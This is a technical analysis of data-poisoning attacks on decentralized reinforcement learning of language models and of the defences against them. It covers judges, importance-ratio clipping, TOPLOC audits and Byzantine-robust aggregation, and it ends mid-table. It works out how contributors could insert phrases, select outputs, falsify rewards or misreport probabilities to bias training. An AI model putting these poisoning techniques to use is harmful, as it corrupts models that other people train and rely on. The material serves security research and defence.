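False arithmetic spread until about iteration 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. Vertical sharing may explain the delay. If the attacker writes every completion in a group and the judge rejects them all, the advantages are all zero, so the models learn nothing. They can learn to avoid the error only when it appears in a group that also contains accepted answers, which becomes more likely once honest models start making the error themselves.

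The judge did not stop the length attack because long answers can be correct and relevant. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each kind of task. This would cap the damage, but the limit would have to allow for problems that need long solutions.

They also tried using the model in training as its own judge, to avoid running a second model. At first, it often failed to give a clear verdict. Later it accepted everything, because training rewarded it for solving problems but not for judging correctly.

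Blagoev and colleagues overstate their results in the abstract, where they write that their defences prevent every attack except the one on length. The likelihood check did not stop false arithmetic, which also spread for about 50 iterations under the judge. None of the attackers adapted to either defence. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might add text that gets the judge to accept a completion, but they leave such attacks to future work.

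A more precise remedy would grade each part of a completion separately, rewarding a correct solution while penalizing an injected phrase. Blagoev and colleagues list this as future work, but they call a perfect grader of this kind impractical because it would already have to perform the task well and judge every token accurately.

### Networks with different models

*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper on sharing completions, reports gains in six combinations of different models, including some in which a stronger model learned from a weaker one.

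The F-TIS study, by the same three researchers and a fourth, found that sharing completions can do harm even without an attacker. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on each other's completions as if they were their own, both did significantly worse than they would have alone. With F-TIS, which corrects for the difference between the models and filters out some completions, both performed about as well on the original task as they did alone. On a harder mathematics test, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 40.6% to 47%, but the larger model's fell from 57.5% to 54%.

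Horizontal sharing made the larger model noticeably worse, so networks of different models have a reason to use vertical sharing. These networks also can't use the likelihood check unless each node keeps a copy of every other node's model. Without those copies, they would have to rely on a judge, and the attacks they face do not weaken as honest models improve.

The filter in F-TIS does not make up for this. It drops a completion if the receiver's model assigns it a very low probability and its reward is not above the group's average. It keeps unlikely completions with above-average rewards because the model can learn a better way to solve the problem from them. A correct answer with an injected phrase is also unlikely and has an above-average reward, so the filter would keep it. Blagoev and colleagues did not test F-TIS with malicious nodes.

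## Importance-ratio clipping as a filter

An attacker can insert a phrase into a correct answer and still earn the full reward, even if the model would almost never have written that phrase. The importance ratio, which PPO and GRPO already calculate, could reveal such insertions. It is each token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under an earlier policy, ideally the behaviour policy that generated the rollout. Both methods clip this ratio, which means they stop rewarding changes beyond a set limit. Clipping can filter out inserted text only if the denominator reflects where the text came from, which it does not in INTELLECT-2.

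### The clipped objective

For a token with advantage A and importance ratio r, the trainer maximises

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With ε = 0.2, clip replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. When the first term is smaller, the gradient is r · A · ∇log π, so the token's contribution is weighted by r. When the second term is smaller, it is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. The table uses advantages of 1 and −1 and ratios of 0.5 and 2.

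| Advantage | Ratio | The two terms | Effect on the token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Low (0.5) | 0.5 and 0.8 | Shrinks to weight 0.5 |
| Positive | High (2) | 2 and 1.2 | Vanishes |
| Negative | Low (0.5) | −0.5 and −0.8 | Vanishes |
| Negative | High (2) | −2 and −1.2 | Passes with weight 2 |

Importance-ratio clipping is meant to stop one set of rollouts from moving the policy too far. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, those rollouts no longer push its probability further in that direction.

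A poisoned but correct completion normally has a positive advantage. If the trained policy assigns its text a low probability, the first row applies and the clip is inactive, so any screening comes from multiplying by r.

### Which probability goes in the denominator

Suppose a token in the attacker's phrase has a probability of 0.9 under the contributor's policy and 0.001 under the policy being trained. If the contributor reports the 0.9 truthfully, the importance ratio is 0.001/0.9, or about 0.001, and the token has little weight in the update.

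That would work well as a filter because it would suppress the phrase and keep the calculation around it, much like the token-by-token grader that Blagoev and colleagues consider impractical. It would also keep rare tokens from honest contributors. If an honest contributor samples a token that has a probability of 0.001 under the assigned policy, both probabilities in the ratio are 0.001, so the ratio is 1 and the token counts in full.

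But only the contributor knows how it produced the text. An attacker can generate a completion with a different policy, run the assigned policy over it, and report the 0.001 it assigns to a token as the denominator, which makes the ratio 1. The trainer can't detect this by recalculating the probability, because the reported value is correct for the assigned policy.

The trainer can instead ignore the reports and calculate the denominator from its own current policy. The numerator and denominator then come from the same model, so the ratio starts at 1 for any text.

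In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues calculate the importance ratio's denominator with the policy at the start of the optimisation step rather than the policy that produced the rollout. They did this because the probabilities from vLLM, the program that generated the text, were numerically unstable. Ignoring which policy produced the rollout also seemed to do little harm when contributors were honest. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards rose as fast with rollouts up to four steps old as with fresh ones.

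Each step of the INTELLECT-2 run used 4,096 rollouts in eight batches of 512, with an update after each batch. Every ratio is 1 in the first batch, and by the eighth the ratio shows how much the previous seven updates have changed a token's probability. It therefore measures drift within the step and gives no information about who or what wrote the text.

Clipping didn't affect the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues either. They made one update per set of completions and used the current policy as the denominator, so every ratio was 1. They left the clip out because it would have had no effect.

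*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* helps explain why training tolerates text from any source. It derives a close relative of GRPO without assuming that the rollouts come from a particular policy, which helps attackers as much as it helps trainers with slightly old data.

### The two-sided clip in INTELLECT-2

The last row of the table has no upper limit. If a token in a wrong answer has a ratio of 100, its gradient is 100 times the normal size. Jaghouar and colleagues saw spikes in the loss and the gradient that led to the collapse of the model, particularly as their models got larger, and identified this case as a major cause. They added a second limit, δ:

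min( min(r, δ) · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With the paper's settings of ε = 0.2 and δ = 4, a token with a negative advantage has weight r up to a ratio of 4 and zero weight above it. δ doesn't affect tokens with positive advantages, because their gradient already vanishes above a ratio of 1.2.

Training became much more stable, but gradients and the share of clipped tokens still grew over time in the 32-billion-parameter models, so the trainer also scaled down any combined gradient with a norm above 0.1. This scaling doesn't change the attackers' share of the gradient, unlike norm bounding, which scales down each contributor's update separately.

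Jaghouar and colleagues present the two-sided clip as a remedy for instability, not as a security measure. It would add some security in a system that accepts reported probabilities. An attacker in such a system could submit a wrong answer made of ordinary words and claim a probability of 0.001 for a word whose real probability is 0.5. The ratio would be 500, and under the one-sided clip the trainer would penalize that word with 500 times the normal weight. The two-sided clip with δ = 4 would limit the weight to 4. INTELLECT-2 already prevents this attack by calculating the probabilities itself.

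### How much clipping slows poisoning

Clipping still removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than about 20% per step. If each step raised it by exactly that much, a token would need about 34 steps to go from 0.001 to 0.5:

ln(0.5/0.001) / ln(1.2) = 34.1

A longer phrase takes hardly any more time to learn, because training raises the probabilities of all its tokens at once. If a phrase has five tokens that each start at a probability of 0.001, each reaches 0.87 after about 37 steps, and the model then writes the whole phrase half the time.

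This is a modest delay, since the phrase attack by Blagoev and colleagues took about 40 iterations even without clipping.

Updates can also push a token's probability past the 20% limit. The clip removes a token's gradient only after its probability has passed the limit, so one large update can overshoot. Common optimisers such as Adam carry momentum from earlier gradients, which can keep raising the token's probability after its own gradient has vanished. Because all tokens share the same parameters, a rollout on one prompt can also make the phrase more likely on another prompt, where the ratio may still be within the range.

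Clipping also limits how quickly the policy can learn useful behavior from honest contributors. With ε = 0.2, a useful token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token that starts above 0.83 can never reach the limit because its probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering ε would slow the learning of rare useful behavior as much as it slows rare attacks.

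### Comparing the sampler with the trainer

Large runs usually generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with separate training software. The two programs round numbers and order calculations differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Since 2025, this mismatch has given developers another reason to care about the behaviour policy. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens with a probability of 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer.

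Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found larger differences in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network. A tiny rounding difference can change the selection. The differences between the two also grew in long responses and as training went on, and they could crash a run.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ratios:

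mismatch ratio k = trainer's probability / sampler's probability, both with the weights that generated the text

update ratio ρ = trainer's probability now / trainer's probability with those earlier weights

The PPO clip acts on ρ. The product k · ρ compares the current policy with the program that wrote the text, so k contains the information about which program wrote it, which INTELLECT-2 leaves out. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, describes the same arrangement, in which one policy generates the text, a second serves as the reference for clipping, and a third is being trained.

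Multiplying each gradient by the exact k would correct the mismatch on average, but a few enormous ratios would dominate. In measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues' upper bound on the error was more than twenty times as high with exact correction as without any. Practical methods therefore limit k:

- **Truncated importance sampling**, the method of Yao and colleagues, replaces k with min(k, C) for a fixed cap C.
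- **IcePop**, introduced by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, multiplies the token's gradient by k if k lies within a fixed range and drops the token otherwise. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, uses the range 0.5 to 5 and keeps the PPO clip as well.
- **The masking in INTELLECT-3** applies the same range to k · ρ, without a separate clip. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, also drop a whole rollout if any token's ratio falls below 0.00001.
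- **Sequence-level masking** accepts or rejects a response as a whole. *P1-VL* (2026) rejects a rollout if the geometric mean of its token ratios exceeds a threshold.

These methods help honest training. IcePop raised a 16.8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by over 14% from a base of 63%, and scored about 6% higher than truncated importance sampling in relative terms. In the Ring-1T run, gradients and the gap between the programs grew rapidly under ordinary GRPO, and IcePop stabilised both. Senghaas and colleagues call two-sided masking critical because the mismatch could crash a run several days in. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncation stabilises training even when the sampler uses heavily compressed weights.

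*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), a study of seven open-source training frameworks, lists two-sided clipping, masked importance sampling and a sequence-level mask from DeepSeek among the methods these frameworks include.

Fixed ranges can become less effective during training, even without an attacker. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), several of whom developed IcePop, found that IcePop masked fewer tokens as training progressed, although the gap between the two programs kept widening. They replaced the range with a limit on the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities for each token.

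### If the contributor lies about the denominator

In the experiments above, the developers ran both programs themselves. Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 on a cluster of 512 GPUs, not on outsiders' machines, so they could trust the sampler's probabilities. Yu and colleagues specify that the denominator must be the raw value recorded when the token was sampled, but in an open run a hostile contributor controls that value.

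The table shows the weight of the phrase token from earlier, which has a probability of 0.001 under the trained policy, if its advantage is positive and the policy has not changed since the rollout. The cap of 2 for truncated importance sampling is an example value.

| Method | Truthful report of 0.9 | False report of 0.001 | Most favourable false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO clip with a reported denominator | 0.001 | 1 | 1.2 |
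| INTELLECT-2, which ignores reports | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated importance sampling, C = 2 | 0.001 | 1 | 2 |
| IcePop or INTELLECT-3 masking | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The last column shows that a correction meant to stabilise training can make an attack stronger. Under IcePop's range, an attacker who reports 0.0002 gives the token five times the normal weight. If three contributors in ten do this for every token in their correct rollouts, their share of the total weight rises from 30% to 68% (15/22), assuming everyone sends the same number of tokens. With truncation at 2, their share rises to 46%.

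A trainer might notice such inflation by monitoring the average of k, which is 1 when contributors sample and report honestly. The training library swift can log this average and the share of truncated or masked samples without applying any correction. But an adaptive attacker can keep the average at 1. In a completion of 1,000 tokens, for example, it could give ten phrase tokens a ratio of 4.9 and the other 990 a ratio of 0.96. The uneven weights would still lower the effective sample size, which swift also logs, from 1 to 0.87. Honest mismatch lowers it too, so the trainer would need to know the normal range for each kind of hardware.

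Sequence-level masks have a different gap. Suppose the attacker truthfully reports a probability of 0.9 for each of five phrase tokens, and the other 995 ratios are 1. The geometric mean is 0.97, so a rule like the one in P1-VL, which rejects only high means, accepts the rollout. Weighting the rollout by the plain product of the ratios, about 10⁻¹⁵, would effectively remove it. But the product also shrinks for long honest rollouts. If honest log-ratios average −0.001, the product for 10,000 tokens is about 0.00005.

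Truthful reports would not expose the length attack anyway, because its ratios are honestly close to 1.

These methods would mostly catch accidental faults. A machine with the wrong checkpoint or a numerical fault reports its real probabilities, which the trainer can detect as different from its own. A contributor who secretly runs a cheaper model would also be detectable if they reported that model's probabilities. To avoid detection, they would have to run the assigned model over the finished text, which costs less than generating the text with it.

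The trainer could keep the stability benefit without trusting anyone by running the assigned checkpoint in its own copy of the inference engine and using the resulting probabilities as denominators. The attacker then couldn't inflate its weight, but k would measure only the difference between the two programs, and the phrase token would again get a weight of about 1. To find foreign text, the trainer has to check whether the probability itself is low, as the top-50 check and INTELLECT-2's audits do.

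### What the masks cost honest exploration

With perfectly matched software, a ratio test would cost honest contributors nothing, however unusual their rollouts. With real software, most of the cost falls on rare tokens. Yu and colleagues show that

k = p + (1 − p) · m

where p is the trainer's probability for the token. The factor m is the trainer's odds for the token, p/(1 − p), divided by the sampler's odds. If m is 6, a token with p = 0.9 has a ratio of 1.5 and stays within IcePop's range. A token with p = 0.001 has a ratio of 5.995, and IcePop drops it. In their measurements, the spread of m varied by less than a factor of two between very likely and very unlikely tokens, so a fixed range mainly removes unlikely ones. A new way of solving a problem often begins with such a token.

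Truncated importance sampling is gentler because it reduces the token's weight to the cap instead of to zero. Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling, varies the cap with the token's probability:

weight = min( k, 1 + λ · (1 − p) )

The constant λ sets how much disagreement the trainer accepts. This method had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models. An early version set the cap so close to 1 for very likely tokens that it acted on rounding errors, and average accuracy was 29.0 instead of 34.8. In an open run, however, calibrated caps would give the attacker the most room on improbable tokens, including those in its phrase.

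INTELLECT-3's rule is the harshest on a rare success, since a single token can get the whole rollout discarded. The rule should seldom apply to honest text, because k can never be smaller than p, so before any updates only tokens the trainer gives a probability below 0.00001 can trigger it. But rollouts in that run could have up to 65,536 tokens. If one honest token in a million triggered the rule, the trainer would discard about 6% of rollouts of that length, possibly including the only correct answer to a prompt.

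## The checks used in INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 used separate checks on rollouts before training because its importance ratios don't show where a rollout came from. These checks are good at catching contributors who cheat to save computation. They are much less effective against a contributor who runs the right model but chooses which outputs to submit, or who reports false rewards.

### An open run with a trusted trainer

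The company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. Anyone could contribute rollouts, and Jaghouar and colleagues said at the run's launch that a machine with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards was enough to take part. Contributors also graded their own rollouts, and trusted validators checked the results before training.

Training started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and used 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 compute contributors by name or pseudonym, so the network may not have been much larger than the ten-contributor network in the running example.

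The published training recipe has no robust aggregation rule. Validators accept or reject each file of rollouts, and the trainer treats accepted rollouts the same regardless of who sent them. Contributors still differ in influence, because faster machines produce more rollouts and because the trainer averages the loss over tokens. A 10,000-token completion therefore has five times the weight of a 2,000-token completion with the same advantage.

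### One submission, check by check

A contributor's machine queries a server to find which training step still needs rollouts, then downloads the model's weights. It compares a checksum of the download with the trainer's, because an honest contributor who used corrupted weights could be penalised.

The machine can't choose its own prompts. It draws them at random, starting from a fixed seed:

seed = node address · step + number of submissions for this step

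The node address identifies the contributor's machine. If the address were 1,000, the third submission in step 40 would have the seed 1,000 × 40 + 2 = 40,002. A validator can repeat the draw and compare the prompts. This catches contributors who pick easy prompts or reuse problems they have already completed. But someone with many addresses could calculate in advance which prompts each would receive and use only the addresses with the most suitable prompts. The trainer could make this harder by adding to the seed a number that it reveals only when the step begins.

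While it generates text, the machine builds a proof with TOPLOC, a method for verifying which model processed a text. Every 32 tokens, it condenses the model's final hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model calculates the next token's probabilities, into a short code. A validator later runs the assigned model over the finished text in one pass and compares the resulting hidden states with the code. The comparison tolerates small rounding differences between GPUs but detects a different model, a changed prompt or a compressed version of the assigned model.

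A contributor could get around this proof by generating the text with a smaller model and then running the assigned model over it once. The validator therefore also checks the probabilities the assigned model gives to the tokens in the text. The distribution of these probabilities has a single peak near 1 if the assigned model generated the text, but text from a smaller model adds a second peak near 0, from tokens the assigned model would almost never choose.

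Another check catches contributors who cut completions short to save computation. A completion must either reach the maximum length or end with the end-of-sequence token, which the model produces when it is done. In the second case, the model must have given that token a probability above 0.1. A contributor can still save some computation by stopping at the first place where this probability passes 0.1, even if the model would usually continue from there.

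The last two checks are simpler. One requires reported numbers, such as rewards and advantages, to lie within preset bounds, and the other requires the file to be in a format the training program can load. These checks catch out-of-range values and files that would crash the trainer, which seem more likely to come from faulty software than from a careful attacker.

According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), the contributor uploads a finished file, an event on a blockchain alerts the validators, and the trainer reads the file if they accept it.

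### Costs and penalties

Building the proofs slowed generation by only about 1%. A validator can check a completion up to 100 times faster than a contributor can generate it, and Jaghouar and colleagues verified only random subsets of the submitted data. Verification typically took less than a minute. After the trainer had sent out new weights, collecting a full batch of verified rollouts took about 22 minutes in the experiment with shorter answers and 29 minutes in the one with longer answers.

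A contributor whose file fails a check can be slashed and loses its place in the run, even if the failure was a false alarm. The end-of-sequence check can reject honest work because an honestly run model occasionally stops where stopping was unlikely. If that happened once in 10,000 completions, a contributor with 1,000 audited completions would have about a 10% chance of eviction. Jaghouar and colleagues publish neither the share of data they audited nor the number of files they rejected, so the rates of fraud and false alarms in the run are unknown.

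### Choosing among genuine outputs

The seed fixes the prompts but not the random choices the model makes when it answers them. A contributor can therefore submit only the answers it prefers, as in Blagoev and colleagues' length attack, and each answer passes all the checks.

INTELLECT-2 used a group of 16 completions for each prompt. Contributors reported advantages as well as rewards, which suggests vertical sharing, where one contributor generates the whole group.

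Suppose a model answers a programming problem correctly half the time, and 10% of its answers, right or wrong, use a particular library. An attacker who wants the model to use that library more often could generate 160 answers. On average, eight would be correct and use the library, and 72 would be wrong and not use it. The attacker submits the eight correct answers that use the library and eight of the wrong ones that don't. The group's success rate is still 50%, but every answer with the library has an advantage of 1 and every answer without it has an advantage of −1. In honest groups, the library has no consistent relation to the reward, so those groups do little to counteract the attack. The attacker's main extra work is generating ten times as many answers as it submits.

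The trainer's own filter could increase the attackers' share of the training data. It drops groups with identical rewards, but attackers can make sure that their groups always contain both successes and failures. If the filter drops half of all honest groups, and three workers in ten are attackers who produce groups as fast as the others, the attackers would supply 46% of the groups used for training (0.3/0.65). This assumes that the filter depends only on whether answers are right. INTELLECT-2 also rewarded answers for having the right length, and length penalties would make most rewards in a group differ, so the filter would drop fewer honest groups if it included them.

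The length reward helps against one attack. Each prompt asked for a certain number of tokens, and the total reward was

task reward − 0.0003 × (difference between the requested and actual length)

An answer that is 1,000 tokens too long therefore loses 0.3 in reward. If the contributor reported the rewards honestly, overlong answers would score worse than other correct answers in the same group, unlike in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments.

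### False rewards

Honest reporting is a large assumption, because contributors graded their own work. According to the technical report by Jaghouar and colleagues, contributors' machines calculated the rewards and ran the tests of model-written code. The report's list of validator checks includes a bounds check on rewards but no regrading of answers, and the report does not mention regrading by the trainer either.

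Suppose a contributor answers honestly but reports every success as a failure and every failure as a success. Without the length penalty, this would reverse the sign of every advantage. If three contributors in ten did this, the average update would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times what it would be if everyone were honest. Training would slow to less than half its normal pace but still move in the right direction.

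A false reward is more dangerous when it favours a particular behaviour. The attacker who wants the model to use a certain library can generate 16 answers instead of 160, then report a reward of 1 for any answer that uses the library and 0 for the rest. About 80% of groups would contain at least one that uses the library.

The bounds check would not catch a false reward of 0 or 1, because both are normal values. Bounds on the total reward would also have to be wide, because completions could be up to about 32,000 tokens long, and an honest answer of that length with a target of 2,000 tokens could lose about 9 points. The checks also don't require the reported advantages to match the reported rewards.

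Regrading would close most of this gap. About 91% of the problems were mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one using little compute. Regrading programming answers requires running tests in a protected environment. Some grading methods can also give different results when repeated. In INTELLECT-3, for example, Senghaas and colleagues used a language model to recheck mathematics answers that their rule-based grader had rejected, because they found that a significant number of those answers were correct. If a validator reran such a grader and got a different reward from the one reported, that alone would not prove fraud.

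### Why audits don't need an honest majority

A TOPLOC validator compares each file with its own calculation, whereas the median and Krum compare contributions with one another. A detectable cheat is therefore equally likely to be caught whether two or eight of the other nine contributors are also cheating.

That chance depends on the audit rate. If the validator audits a random fraction q of files, the probability that m bad files all escape is

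(1 − q)^m

If 10% of files are audited, the probability that none of 20 bad files is audited is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The figures in the next table hold if an audit always detects a bad file and the contributor leaves the run at the first detection.

| Share of files audited | Chance that 20 bad files all escape | Bad files accepted before detection, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 99 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 19 |
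| 10% | 0.12 | 9 |
| 50% | about one in a million | 1 |

At a 10% audit rate, three cheats among ten contributors would get an average of 27 bad files accepted before the validator removed them all, and seven cheats would get 63 accepted. With seven cheats, the validator doesn't need the other three contributors' help to identify them, but the malicious fraction still matters because the cheats can dominate the batches before they are caught. If they can return under new names for free, the process starts again, so the penalty for each lost account has to be high enough to deter them.

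How the validator samples also matters. If it audits one file in ten, an attacker can put 20 bad rollouts in a single file and escape with probability 0.9. If it instead checks ten of the 100 rollouts in every file, which takes the same amount of work, the same attack escapes with probability about 0.10.

Auditing every file would still not catch an attacker who selects genuine outputs or reports false rewards within the bounds.

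### Sampling proofs in SYNTHETIC-2

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (June 2025) acknowledged that the original TOPLOC method also could not detect a contributor feeding arbitrary text into the model. The proof shows that the hidden states belong to the text, but not that the model chose the text. If an attacker inserts a phrase during generation, the hidden states are still genuine. The check for a second peak would probably miss the phrase too, since ten unlikely tokens make up only 0.2% of a 5,000-token completion.

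The trainer in INTELLECT-2 could have checked for such phrases with almost no extra computation. It already calculated the probability of each token in the accepted rollouts, so it could have flagged very unlikely passages in all of them, not just in the audited ones. The threshold for flagging would have had to be lenient because the trainer's policy was slightly newer than the one that generated the text.

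SYNTHETIC-2 was a three-day run that generated a dataset of reasoning examples and did not train a model by reinforcement learning. Contributors supplied 1,253 GPUs. Some models were too large for one machine, so several contributors each ran one stage and passed the results on.

This arrangement required a new way to assign blame. If the final output passes verification, the validator accepts the whole group's work. If it fails, the validator checks the stages in order and penalises the first contributor whose work is wrong, so honest partners don't lose their rewards because of one cheat.

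The other change was a proof that the contributor had sampled the tokens correctly. Sampling can work by adding random numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithms of the token probabilities and choosing the token with the highest total. For example:

| Token | Probability | Logarithm | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.30 | −2.60 |

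The model produces token B. A validator who can reproduce the noise can recalculate the totals in one pass and check that B has the highest, allowing for rounding when two totals are close.

This should stop phrase insertion even if the attacker can choose the noise. If each token in a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.001, only one noise setting in 10³⁰ would produce the phrase at a given place. Selecting among ordinary outputs is much easier, since the attacker only has to try several settings and keep the best result. To prevent this, somebody else would have to fix the noise in advance. Prime Intellect's announcement describes the noise as reproducible but does not specify who chooses it.

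Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that the median cost of verifying a proof was 1/25 of the cost of redoing the work. At that rate, checking every sample would add about 4% to the cost of generation, and checking a tenth of them 0.4%.

The release also reports 37 slashes in four million samples and calls this a false positive rate of 0.000925%. A false positive is an honest contributor penalised by mistake, but the company does not explain how it knew that all 37 slashes were mistakes. If they were, the system penalised no cheats during the run. If some were deserved, the false positive rate is lower than reported. The rate also does not measure how much fraud went undetected.

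### Trusted machines in later runs

In July 2025, Prime Intellect planned to use the SYNTHETIC-2 tasks in another distributed reinforcement learning run. But Senghaas and colleagues trained the company's next large model, INTELLECT-3, without outsiders' machines. The software that collected the rollouts also ran the graders, so no outside contributor reported its own reward.

Outsiders could contribute in a different way, by publishing environments in an open registry. An environment packages tasks with the program that grades the answers. A malicious environment could reward the wrong behaviour in every rollout that used it, even if trusted machines generated them all. The risk in INTELLECT-3 was probably limited, because the company published the main mathematics, programming, science and logic environments under its own name.

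INTELLECT-2 appears to be Prime Intellect's only large reinforcement learning run so far with rollouts from untrusted contributors. The company's announcements between SYNTHETIC-2 and early 2026 include no other run open to outside computers. The documentation for its training software, *PRIME-RL*, recommends the company's own platform, which offers anything from a single rented GPU to a reserved cluster of more than 1,000. Prime Intellect also offers a newer collection of about 365,000 tasks for training on its own infrastructure.

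## Telling stale contributions from malicious ones

A contributor's work can fail a check only because it is late. In INTELLECT-2, new weights took 14 minutes on average to reach contributors, and the trainer finished a step about every 22 minutes. An honest machine with a slow connection could easily be using an old checkpoint. The trainer must then use the machine's work, discard it or penalise the contributor.

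### Why a slow contributor looks like an attacker

Suppose the honest updates in the running example average (1, 2) at the current checkpoint, but three steps ago they averaged (2.2, 1.7). An honest contributor still using the old checkpoint sends roughly (2.2, 1.7), which is 1.24 from the current average. The malicious update (0.55, 1.1), which shortens the training step, is 1.01 away. Any distance limit that admits the stale update also admits the malicious one.

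A contributor's history doesn't reliably distinguish stale contributions from malicious ones either. A machine that is always three steps behind deviates in much the same direction as long as the model keeps moving the same way, so momentum would make it stand out as an attacker would.

Stale rollouts can also be mistaken for malicious ones. If the old checkpoint gave a token a probability of 0.05 and the current policy gives it 0.01, the text looks less likely than it was when the contributor generated it. Text from a different model can also look unlikely under the current policy.

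Krum and the median need a group of updates to compare, but in asynchronous training the trainer updates the model whenever a contribution arrives, so there is no group. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) creates one by collecting updates in several buffers and averaging each buffer, then takes the median of the averages.

Fast contributors send more updates, so *Weight for Robustness* (2025) assumes that fewer than half of the updates are malicious, rather than fewer than half of the contributors. If three of ten machines are malicious and each is three times as fast as the honest ones, they send 9 of every 16 updates, or 56%, which violates this assumption.

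### Kardam

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, introduced Kardam, the first asynchronous training method designed to tolerate Byzantine contributors. It relies on the fact that, on a smooth loss, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the gradient. When an update arrives, the trainer calculates

‖new gradient − last accepted gradient‖ / ‖current model − previous model‖

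It compares the result with a similar ratio for each contributor, calculated from that contributor's last two gradients. With f = 3 and ten contributors, the new ratio must not exceed the seventh-lowest of these.

This test also penalises staleness. Suppose the model moves the same distance in the same direction at every step, the loss has constant curvature, and the gradients are noiseless. If the last accepted gradient came from the previous model, a gradient from five steps ago has four times the ratio of a fresh one. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removes contributors who are slower or faster than the rest.

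A second filter limits how often the same contributors can update the model. With f = 3, it ensures that at least four of any seven consecutive accepted updates are honest. Some limit is necessary. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that no method can tolerate even one attacker if delays and the number of consecutive updates from one contributor are both unlimited, because the attacker could supply every update while the honest ones were delayed.

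The trainer also gives older updates less weight, for example by multiplying an update that is τ steps old by e^(−0.2τ). An update five steps old then has 0.37 times the weight of a fresh one. But contributors declare which checkpoint they used, so an attacker can avoid this reduction by claiming to have used the latest one.

The convergence proof requires n > 3f + 1, so a group of ten contributors (n) with three attackers (f) just misses the condition. The proof also assumes that honest gradients are correct on average and have bounded variance. Part of the error bound depends on that variance and doesn't shrink with more training.

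In the 2018 test, three of ten contributors multiplied their gradients by −10, and Kardam rejected every malicious update. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) repeated the attack with four and eight attackers among ten contributors and found that Kardam also rejected nearly 99% of the honest updates. Both counts exceed Kardam's limit, so this result doesn't contradict the proof. However, *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* tested Kardam with only three Byzantine contributors and found that, under one attack, it rejected honest and malicious gradients at about the same rate.

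### Comparing updates with a trusted gradient

The trainer can instead compare each update with a gradient v that it computes from its own trusted data. In Zeno++, the trainer first rescales the update g to the length of v. It then accepts g if

γ · (v · g) − ρ · ‖g‖² ≥ −γ · ε

Here v · g is the inner product and γ is the learning rate. Raising ρ makes the test stricter, and raising ε makes it more lenient. The left-hand side estimates how much the update would reduce the loss, minus a penalty for its size. Because g and v have the same length, an update passes exactly when the cosine of the angle between them is at least ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖².

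With Xie and colleagues' settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1) and gradient v = (1, 2), an update passes if its cosine with v is at least 0. The stale update (2.2, 1.7) passes with a cosine of 0.90, and the reversed update (−10, −20) fails. An attacker could send (2, −0.9), which passes with a cosine of 0.04 but barely helps training. If v shrinks to (0.1, 0.2), the required cosine falls to −1.98, so even an exact reversal, with a cosine of −1, passes. Short gradients are common in reinforcement learning on hard tasks.

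The convergence theorem for Zeno++ places no limit on the fraction of malicious contributors or on contributors' delays. It assumes a smooth loss, bounded gradients, and a v that is recent, never zero and close to the true gradient. The error bound vanishes only if the learning rate γ shrinks faster than ρ, but then the required cosine, which contains ρ/γ, eventually exceeds 1 and the trainer rejects even a perfect update. With settings that let honest updates through, part of the error bound remains however long training lasts.

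In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, Zeno++ with four attackers among ten workers learned slightly more slowly than ordinary asynchronous training without an attack. It still made reasonable progress with eight attackers, but it rejected about half of the honest updates.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, used a test of both direction and length. The trainer accepts g if

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ · ‖v‖

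Their experiments used λ = 1.5 or 1.8. With v = (1, 2) and λ = 1.5, the limit is 3.35, so the stale update passes easily. The update (−0.5, −1), which is half the size of v and points in the opposite direction, also passes. If three in ten updates were (−0.5, −1) and the rest were (1, 2), training would move at 55% of its normal pace. The attackers would need more than two thirds of the updates to reverse it.

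AFLGuard's theorem holds for any number of malicious contributors, but it assumes strongly convex losses, honest contributors who draw from the same data, and a trusted gradient that is always up to date. The error bound also shrinks over time only if λ is below 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the settings in the experiments.

The table gives classification errors on CIFAR-10 from the AFLGuard study, with 8 of 40 contributors malicious. The attackers designed their updates to get past AFLGuard.

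| Method | Malicious fraction its theorem covers | Error without attack | Error under attack |
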